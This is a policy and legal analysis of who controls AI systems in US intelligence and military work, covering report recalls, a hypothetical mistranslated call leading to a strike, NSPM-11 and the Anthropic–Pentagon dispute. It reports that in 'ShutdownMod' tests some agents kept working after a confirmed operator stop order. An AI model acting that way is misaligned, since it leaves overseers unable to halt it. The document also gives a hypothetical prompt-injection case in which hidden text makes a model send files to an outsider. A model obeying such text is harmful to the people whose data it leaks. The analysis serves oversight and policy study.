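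Nine of the 18 U.S. intelligence agencies are in the Defense Department, including the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA's director is under the authority of the Secretary of Defense but collects national intelligence according to priorities set by the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). If their instructions conflict, only the President has authority over both the Secretary and the DNI. For most of the time since 2010, the NSA's director has also led Cyber Command, a combatant command.

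*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the current Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. The move might speed up the overdue rules on AI in intelligence. It also leaves one person weighing national economic policy against limits on the agencies' own use of AI.

### Three kinds of legal authority

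Military operations, intelligence collection and covert action have different legal bases. Military orders follow the operational branch of the chain of command. The main legal bases for collection are the National Security Act of 1947 and President Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12333 of 1981. Guidelines approved by the Attorney General limit what agencies may do with information about Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs most electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

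A covert action aims to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The President must approve it in a written "finding", normally in advance, and the government must inform the congressional intelligence committees. The legal definition excludes traditional military activities and operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence.

The same people can work under more than one of these authorities. Navy SEALs carried out the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but they did so under the CIA, as a covert action. Leon Panetta, then CIA director, later said that he had formally commanded the mission but that the real commander was Admiral William McRaven, who directed the troops.

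An AI agent could cross from one authority to another much faster. It might enter a foreign network to copy files, which is collection, and then find a way to disable an air-defence computer, which would be a military operation or a covert action. Disabling the computer might take only one more command, but a different person has to authorise it. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes the NSA and Cyber Command as increasingly working in settings where collection, analysis, decisions and cyber effects happen continuously instead of in sequence. Oktenli's idea of checking permissions outside the model would be useful here, with the check placed where the legal basis changes.

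### Outside checks

Inspectors general investigate abuse and waste from inside the agencies, with some legal independence. The CIA's director can stop an investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on surveillance under FISA. The Chief Justice selects its judges from the federal courts. For some large programmes aimed at foreigners overseas, the court has reviewed the procedures once a year instead of approving each target. It has no role in most collection done entirely abroad, and it relies largely on the government to report its own violations.

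Agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The committees can hold hearings and Congress can cut off money, but the committees cannot veto an operation. The armed services committees oversee military operations, so they may share responsibility with the intelligence committees for reviewing an intelligence agency's mistake that leads to an air strike.

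These bodies mostly work over weeks or months, so they could discover that a translation program regularly gets one dialect wrong but could hardly stop a single bad translation from reaching a commander. They also depend on records, so all of them are less effective when an agency doesn't log what its AI did.

### Monitoring a judgement

Agencies already use AI for much of this work. The Cipher Brief reports that NSA software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can focus on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. It also says some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The CIA plans "AI coworkers" that will help analysts draft and edit, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The DIA is preparing its chat tool to work with AI agents. Its chief AI officer,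 Major General Robert Kinney, said in ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (2026) that more work is needed on how agents should interact with one another.

An agency can log what these systems receive and produce, but their outcomes are even harder to monitor than those of an air strike. If a report gives a 70% chance that a country will test a missile this year and no test takes place, the report may still have been sound. An agency can score a hundred such forecasts and see whether about 70 came true, but this works only for questions with a clear answer and a date, not for a judgement that a general has lost faith in the president. A good warning can also look wrong afterwards if the government acted on it and prevented the attack.

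Agencies therefore tend to check the method instead. The ODNI directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to cite a source whenever a judgement depends on one. The citation should point to the most original source suitable for analysis. Since December 2024, a further standard has covered citations of open-source material, including AI-powered services, as Federal News Network reported. These rules help a reviewer find unsupported claims, but they help less when the source itself is wrong.

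Secrecy also makes control harder. Agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments, and a person needs permission for each one as well as a security clearance. A log that shows an AI agent's inputs is at least as secret as the most secret of them. As a result, an engineer may read the log without ever learning that a strike took place, and the commander who sees the result may not be allowed to read the log.

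Intelligence Community Directive 505, the DNI's main policy on AI, could reinforce this. If an AI system might reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output takes the highest classification of all that data, unless staff apply a different marking under existing guidance. Connecting an agent to more databases could therefore reduce the number of people who may read its work. The directive also requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, which would require at least a few people with access to every compartment the agent used.

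### Recalling a report

Intelligence agencies correct a false report mainly by withdrawing it. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* sets out five kinds of notice. An administrative revision fixes an error such as a spelling mistake, and a substantive revision changes the content without invalidating the report. An administrative recall withdraws a report for a technical, legal or policy reason, for example because it identifies an American. A substantive recall withdraws a report because of serious doubts about its accuracy, source or reasoning. A FISA-compliance recall requires recipients to remove the report and prevent its further use.

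The recall notice must go to everyone who received the original product, explain the reason for the recall and state what recipients should do. Each agency must be able to identify its own products that repeat or rely on the recalled one, and promptly warn the people who received them. A shared database is supposed to let any reader check whether a report is still valid. The rules use words such as "promptly" and "quickly" but set no deadline in hours.

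A warning about a source helps only if people can connect it to the reports that relied on that source. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned other agencies that an Iraqi defector had fabricated information. His claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories still appeared in the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued its first common rules on recalling intelligence reports in August 2005. Under the current version, agencies should link recall notices electronically to the original report whenever possible.

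AI makes unlawfully collected data harder to delete. An agency can remove a call from its database, but a model trained on the call may retain something from it, and an AI agent may have copied the contents into its notes. Halting collection keeps the problem from growing but doesn't affect reports already in circulation. Deletion can also destroy evidence an inspector general needs, so an agency should record what it deleted and why, without keeping the content.

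Recalls can also be controversial. In February 2026 CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products, the oldest at least 11 years old. CIA (2026) said that they did not meet its analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them from hundreds of reports, and internal reviewers agreed. New Kerala's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the CIA would delete the reports from its databases.

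Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected that the recommendation came from political appointees and argued that intelligence professionals should make such judgements (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Stabile examined one of the withdrawn reports, on women in white supremacist violence, and considered its analysis strong (*Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, 2026). Whoever is right about these reports, officials who can recall a false conclusion can also remove one they dislike. This is a good reason to let inspectors general and the committees see both the original report and why it was withdrawn.

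### A mistranslated phone call

Suppose the NSA records a call in which a militia officer says that some rockets are no longer at a flour mill. The line is noisy, and an AI agent misses the negative, so its fluent English translation puts the rockets at the mill. The CIA uses the NSA's report in a finished assessment, and a combatant command uses the assessment to support an air strike. The times below are invented.

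| Stage | Who could correct the error | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, Monday 02:00 | NSA linguists | Listening to the recording, or a second program that translates it differently |
| NSA report, Monday noon | The NSA officer who releases it | A label showing that no linguist has checked the translation |
| CIA assessment, Tuesday | The analyst and the CIA's reviewers | Asking the NSA to recheck the one sentence on which the judgement depends |
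| Target nomination, Wednesday | The command's intelligence staff | New pictures of the mill, or a check on whether the sources are really separate |
| Strike approval, Thursday noon | The commander, advised by a lawyer | Asking when and how anyone last confirmed that the rockets were there |
| Strike, Thursday 18:00 | The operator, until it is too late to abort | Mill workers arriving for a shift |
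| Afterwards | Damage assessors, then the NSA and CIA | No sign of exploding rockets, or reports of civilian deaths |

On Wednesday, the command puts the mill on its target list, and authority passes from the intelligence chain to the military chain. Until then, the NSA and CIA can correct the error by withdrawing their reports. Afterwards, they can still withdraw the reports, but only someone in the military chain can call off the strike.

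The best chance to catch the mistake is at the start, because only the NSA is likely to have both the recording and people who speak the language. Later readers see a clear sentence with nothing odd about it. Directive 505 requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" what AI recommends or finds, but a CIA analyst who can't hear the call or speak the language has little reason to do so.

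A second source may give false reassurance. Suppose the CIA also has a report from an allied service that places the rockets at the mill. If each report has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. But if the ally repeated the NSA's report, the chance that both are wrong is still 20%. Citing the most original source is meant to reveal such repetition, though an ally might not disclose where its information came from.

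The command may know even less about a report's sources. Agencies can remove sourcing from versions of a report that they edit for wider release. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, they can also send out a report without full sourcing, as long as they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. The command could therefore destroy the mill four weeks before it receives the sources.

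Suppose an NSA linguist rechecks the call on Thursday at 09:00. The NSA needs two hours to confirm the error and issue a recall. The CIA needs three more to find its assessment and withdraw it, and the command needs another three to work out that the CIA's notice affects the mill. The warning reaches the commander at 17:00, an hour before the strike. If the linguist had started at 11:00, the warning would have arrived an hour after the strike.

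In an emergency, someone would probably call the commander, and few commanders would ignore the call. But the call depends on the NSA knowing who used its report. Even if the command received the NSA's own recall notice at 11:00, it might not connect the notice to its target, because the target file might cite only the CIA assessment. If the commander refused to cancel, the NSA's director could appeal to the Secretary of Defense, who is above them both, but the CIA's director and the commander have no common superior below the President.

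Targeting software could shorten the delay by automatically holding any target whose file relies on a recalled report until an officer reviews it. It could find these targets without revealing secrets because, under ODNI's sourcing rules, some reports carry an unclassified identifier that can stay in the edited version when other source details are removed. The software could follow those identifiers from the target file back through the CIA assessment to the NSA report. This would not work if someone retyped a paragraph without its citation, which is one reason to require AI agents to keep the identifiers when they summarise reports.

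### Which AI rules still apply?

Directive 505 is the closest thing the intelligence agencies have to a detailed rule on controllability. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, and the Trump administration later made technical amendments to reflect its orders on diversity. The directive makes staff responsible for decisions they reach with AI's help. It also requires agencies to register their models, test for unexpected changes in performance and, as far as practical, trace data from input to output. An agency must normally give 30 days' notice before changing an AI system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

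Intelligence agencies must also tell recipients of data if AI produced or substantially influenced it, for instance with a watermark, unless operational or security reasons prevent this. In the mill case, a label reading "machine translation, unchecked" would reveal almost nothing about how the NSA obtained the call, so there would rarely be a good reason to omit it. But the directive binds intelligence agencies and does not require a combatant command to keep the label on its target file.

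Part of the directive now has an uncertain basis. The directive tells agencies to assess the impact of their AI in line with NSM-25, the Biden memorandum, and to adopt at least the restrictions in the memorandum's framework. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". A lawyer could argue that the restrictions survive because the directive adopted them separately, or that they lapsed with the framework.

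The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) listed nine prohibited uses. Several mainly restated existing law, such as the ban on unlawfully suppressing free speech, so losing them may change little. Others added something:

- Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis that relied solely on AI without a clear warning to readers.
- They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight.
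- They could not remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

Directive 505's labelling rule partly replaces the first, but NSPM-11's public text contains nothing as specific as the other two.

The framework also listed "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. Before using AI in these ways, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and take steps against automation bias. It also had to plan how to handle models trained on data that later proved inaccurate or improperly obtained, the deletion problem described above.

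Under the old system, chief AI officers could waive these safeguards for up to a year at a time, but they had to report each waiver within three days, and the government had to publish the number of waivers every year. They could not waive the prohibitions. By contrast, the Department of Homeland Security's September 2026 AI policy allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

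NSPM-11 ordered the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, although a classified or unpublished one may exist. A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* set out how the committee works, mainly for cybersecurity. Protecting a system from hackers is different from judging whether its analysis is sound or its surveillance lawful, so the policy's quality may depend on how much the committee listens to the intelligence agencies and their privacy officers.

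The policy could restore some of what was lost with NSM-25. Under NSPM-11, the policy is to follow the rules for ordinary government AI "to the extent appropriate". Those rules, issued in April 2025, require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses. ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* (2026) reported that the DNI's office was also drafting its own AI blueprint and standards. Even without NSM-25, the U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* requires the DNI to keep AI rules for the intelligence community up to date.

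### What does the ban on unlawful surveillance add?

NSPM-11's ban covers "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum's civil liberties commitments some of the clearest in any US AI policy, but points out that there is no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty to enforce them.

EPIC's main complaints are that the memorandum replaced a framework of concrete steps with a general promise, and that it refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the law also protects noncitizens who count as US persons, such as permanent residents. The first complaint is stronger. The wording about citizens is careless, but a presidential memorandum cannot repeal the protections in FISA or the Constitution, and the ban is not limited to surveillance of citizens. The wording could still do harm if agencies copied it into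 training or software settings.

Nguyen is more favourable to the memorandum. He and Horowitz call its approach "assured intelligence", in which the government adopts commercial AI quickly while building its own ways to test it and decide whether to trust it. Nguyen thinks the government needs both speed and safeguards, and he credits the memorandum with drawing an immediate line against unlawful domestic surveillance. But he says it leaves open whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides where that line is. He wants Congress to write the ban into law.

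His case for better testing is convincing for the mistranslated call, since a test can measure how often a program misses a negative in a noisy recording, but it cannot determine whether the NSA was allowed to record the call. A ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what was already illegal. Anthropic's disputed contract terms went further because they would have barred mass domestic surveillance even where the government considered it lawful.

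The difference matters for commercial data. Agencies can buy some information about Americans, such as location records from phone apps, and have generally taken the view that they don't need a warrant to do so. Reading millions of these records used to take more analysts than any agency could spare, but an AI agent could combine them into a detailed account of where each person goes and whom they meet. If Congress only copied NSPM-11's ban into a statute, this practice would still be governed by policies that the executive branch writes and can change.

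## Who can change or switch off the system, the commander or the supplier?

Private companies supply most of the advanced AI models that the US military and intelligence agencies use. If an officer finds a fault in one, there may be nobody in the chain of command who can correct it. Whether the company can correct it, or can switch the model off against the officer's wishes, depends mainly on where the model runs and who holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds.

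### Who holds the model

With an ordinary cloud service, the company keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and the customer sends requests and gets answers. The company can replace the model overnight, and a unit may find out only when the answers change. A company can also deliver a closed model to machines that the government or a contractor controls. It then cannot change or switch off that copy without access to those machines, but usually only the company can make a better version. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so the government can run, copy and retrain the model without asking anyone.

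| | Supplier's cloud service | Closed model on government-controlled machines | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Supplier | Supplier, plus a copy with the government or its contractor | Anyone who downloads them |
| Who runs the model | Supplier or its cloud partner | Government or contractor | Government or contractor |
| Who can update it | Supplier | Supplier makes the update, government decides whether to install it | Government |
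| Who can restore an earlier version | Supplier, if it still offers one | Government, if it kept a copy and the contract allows it | Government |
| Who can change trained refusals | Supplier | Supplier, by training a new version | Government, by retraining |
| Who can switch it off | Either | Government | Government |

These are typical arrangements, and a contract can change them. Open weights give the government the most control in theory, but retraining requires engineers who are in short supply, and fixing one fault can introduce another. There may also be no supplier required to warn users about newly discovered flaws.

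Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, belongs in the middle column, although cloud companies help to deliver it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement, based on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic has provided the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Correcting the model itself requires training a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

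Suppliers can limit what a model does through its training, through separate software that blocks requests, or through a contract. The commercial version of Claude has all three limits. Claude Gov's monitoring software can only record a risk score, not block requests, and Anthropic cannot see the score. Claude Gov is also trained differently. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that these models "refuse less" when they handle classified material. A contractual limit has no technical effect, so if the customer ignores it, the model may still do what the customer asks.

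A customer who cannot change a model's refusals has to wait for someone who can. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the court saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. A headquarters in the middle of a battle would have less time to wait for such a fix.

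A brigade might use a closed model to summarise drone reports and find, after an update, that it has started leaving out the word "possible" before "rocket launcher". The commander can order the staff to stop using it. But if the supplier sold the whole product, including the screen and the model's standing instructions, the commander may be unable to correct an instruction, cut the model's access to the target list or return to last week's version. The staff could check every summary against the original report, but that would use up the time the model was meant to save. In practice, the commander would mostly be left to choose between putting up with the fault and shutting the system down.

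The Army could avoid much of this without owning the weights. If it controls the software around the model, its officers can edit the standing instructions, limit the data and tools the model can reach, and pause the model. They could also return quickly to the previous version if it were kept installed but idle. Oktenli's permission check outside the model would also help, because it does not rely on the supplier's cooperation.

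### The no-disable clause

NSPM-11 addresses the opposite danger, that a company might switch off a system troops are using. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" come directly after "materially modify". In commentary on the memorandum, Nguyen's paraphrase applies those words to disabling and degrading too, so a company could disable a system if the government agreed. On a narrower reading, the exception covers only modifications, and a company could not have an off switch, even with government approval.

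On either reading, the clause forbids the supplier from being able to stop a model, but a contract cannot remove that ability. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it even if it has promised not to, and the promise only lets the government seek a remedy afterwards. If officials took the wording literally, they would have to move every model that missions depend on to machines outside the supplier's control.

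The clause also does not change the commander's powers. It requires approval from the "Federal Government", which could mean a procurement office in Virginia. It gives a brigade no right to get an earlier version, have the system's refusals changed or have faults repaired promptly.

Agencies must terminate a company's contracts, as far as the law allows, if the company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policy. This also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

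The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as a threat to companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, but the text is less clear. A contractual limit does not give a company the capability to prevent anything, though training a model to refuse requests arguably does. That reading would be a problem for most commercial models, since their developers train them to refuse some requests.

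Termination is also too slow to help during a mission. When the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to remove Anthropic's products, it gave its organisations 180 days to do so. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with the company had collapsed.

### An urgent patch and a dangerous fault

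In a hypothetical case, a supplier learns at 02:00 that hidden text in a document can make its model send files to an outsider. By 06:00 it has a filter that prevents this. In an ordinary cloud service, the supplier would install the filter at once. Under NSPM-11, it must first decide whether the filter is a "material" change, a term the memorandum does not define, and if so, find an official to approve it. The official has good reason to hesitate, because a filter that blocks suspicious documents might also block a captured order that analysts urgently need. But the unit stays exposed until testing is finished, which could take two days.

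A contract could shorten this delay by approving narrow security fixes in advance, naming an on-duty official to approve larger ones, and letting the government undo either. A warning at 02:00 is more urgent, because the commander could then disconnect the model from outside networks within minutes, long before the filter was ready, but the no-disable clause does not require the supplier to warn anyone.

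A dangerous fault is harder to deal with when no patch exists. A supplier might discover that its model sometimes treats two aircraft as one when their paths cross, while a ship is using the model to tell friendly aircraft from missiles. Most customers would be safer if the supplier switched that function off. But the ship may be under attack, and its crew may be able to check crossing paths by hand. The captain should decide, because the supplier cannot see the battle. This works only if the supplier's warning reaches the captain and explains the fault well enough to act on.

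Since Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, it would learn of many faults in military use only if the Pentagon reported them. Keeping the company out prevents it from interfering, but it leaves the government to do the monitoring. Contracts therefore need to require each side to report faults to the other. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers, which could cover the suppliers' side.

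### How the Anthropic dispute began

The no-disable clause followed a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account, based on emails, internal memos and sworn statements. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Those terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated those limits as a security risk, and its counterintelligence agency gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

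In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

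On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

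Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth signed formal designations on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two designations, two rulings

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. One law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In March, Lin suspended the designation under that law, and on 27 August she set it aside. She ruled that the law is aimed at covert acts and does not cover an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and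 had denied it a chance to respond first.

The case also clarified who could control the model. In a memo of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations. On 17 March he told the court that this was reasonably likely. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates, and the government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular to deliver an honest update.

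Michael had also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operational decisions. According to his later account, the company's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policies. If Michael's account is accurate, though, he had reason to object, because an officer who must phone a company before an urgent operation depends on someone outside the chain of command.

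The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend this designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

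On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulating its design, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

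By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court found it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had accepted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage limits, whereas Katsas said it could enforce them through training. Both may be right, because Lin was describing a model already delivered and Katsas's reasoning also applies to the next model.

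The majority has a good technical point that a trained refusal is part of the weights, so a deployed model can refuse a request even if the company has no access to it. Testing gives only partial protection, because a rare refusal can take thousands of trials to find and testers have to think of the right kinds of request. But other suppliers also train their models to refuse things and can change them in the next version, so the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company whose terms the secretary rejects. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent, writing that a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

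On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a narrower law. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case by early December.

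For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker also quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two limits in the California record.

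### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract also says that the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

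Anthropic's limit on weapons use would have stayed the same regardless of the Pentagon's rules, while OpenAI's depends partly on department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Directive 3000.09 already allows some weapons to select and engage targets without a human in the loop.

OpenAI seems to have kept more technical control than Anthropic. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company operates and with security-cleared employees involved. In a leaked internal memo described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". But if the layer works as OpenAI described, it could block a request during a mission, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. That ability is hard to reconcile with the no-disable clause. The deal predates NSPM-11 by three months, so the two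 sides may have changed it since.

### Who should decide what is allowed?

According to Lin's earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the government's position is that the Pentagon must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform. The best reason for this is accountability. Voters can replace a President, Congress can question a secretary and a court-martial can try an officer, but none of them can remove a chief executive who rules out a lawful operation. A headquarters with five suppliers might also have to remember five sets of limits during a battle. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical systems taking the business and keeping control over lawful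 uses.

The supplier's best argument is that it knows where its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in operations. Such a limit resembles a crane's maximum load. A supplier that refuses to sell its product for one purpose also doesn't veto the operation, since the government can buy from someone else. The Cato Institute goes further and argues that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices as speech.

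The argument from expertise supports the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit. Tests can show how often Claude mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher, and if Claude improved enough, the reason for the weapons limit would disappear. Anthropic may understand better than most officials what AI can learn from millions of location records, but as a company it has no special authority on whether the government should be allowed to learn it, which is a question of law and values. For risks of failure, a reasonable compromise would require the maker to disclose what it knows and a senior officer to sign for any decision to go ahead anyway.

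The no-disable clause gives the government control over any model it has put into service. But Nguyen points out that the memorandum does not settle who may decide which uses are lawful, and neither do the court rulings. Lin treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its supplier as undisputed, and the D.C. Circuit decided that the secretary may exclude a supplier. Horowitz questions how the United States benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company's technology.

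### Two meanings of "chain of command"

AI companies also rank the people who give their models instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, calls this ranking a "chain of command". OpenAI's most basic rules come first, and no customer can override them. Instructions from the developer, meaning whoever builds a product on the model, come next, followed by those from the user. Text the model finds in a document or on a web page has no authority by default.

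In a military product built on such a model, the office that writes the standing instructions would be the developer. A general typing a question would be a user, with the same standing as a private unless the software distinguished between them. The company that made the model would rank above everyone in uniform, even though it has no place in the military chain of command.

Officers hold authority by law and can be punished for misusing it, while a model follows its ranking of whose instructions take priority only as far as its training succeeds. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, some agents confirmed that a stop order came from their operator but kept working.

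The developers' ranking still has military uses. The model should ignore a false order hidden in a captured document. A commander's limits on area and time could go into the developer's instructions, so an operator could not loosen them by typing a request. Software outside the model could check the rank and signature of whoever sends an order. However, nobody in the military chain can lift the company's own top-level rules from a closed model. If one of those rules blocked a military use, the Pentagon would have to ask the supplier for a different version, as it did with Claude Gov, or use another model.

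## Who answers for what an AI system does, and should it refuse an unlawful order?

NSPM-11 defines a chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software cannot be a link in it. This is easy to apply to a radio, which only carries orders, but harder to apply to orchestration software, which also assigns tasks. If a colonel tells such a program to destroy the rocket launchers in a valley by noon, it may send forty drones to forty places the colonel never named, in effect giving forty orders as a captain might have done.

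The definition still works if every task can be traced to a person whose order covers it. The colonel chose the kind of target, the valley and the deadline, so an attack within those limits carries out the colonel's order. If the program finds better targets in the next valley and sends a drone there, nobody with authority has ordered that attack. An inspector could test the software by picking one of its tasks at random and asking which officer's order it carried out and whether that officer had the authority to give it.

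AI systems may also pass orders to people. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, imagine a president in 2032 whose AI advisers can send orders directly down the chain of command in case the secretary of defense can't be reached in a crisis. A sergeant who receives one needs to know whether the president gave the order or the software composed it, because the software has no authority of its own. A signed record of who issued the order and which parts the software added would settle that.

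Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly asks whether a system extends a person's will or replaces it. He argues that people who use a system to extend their own will can keep control of the system and remain responsible for what it does. The colonel's program extends the colonel's will in the first valley but not in the second.

The accountability clause in the White House memorandum concerns civil liberties. Responsibility for a wrongful air strike comes from older law.

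### Why command responsibility fits a machine badly

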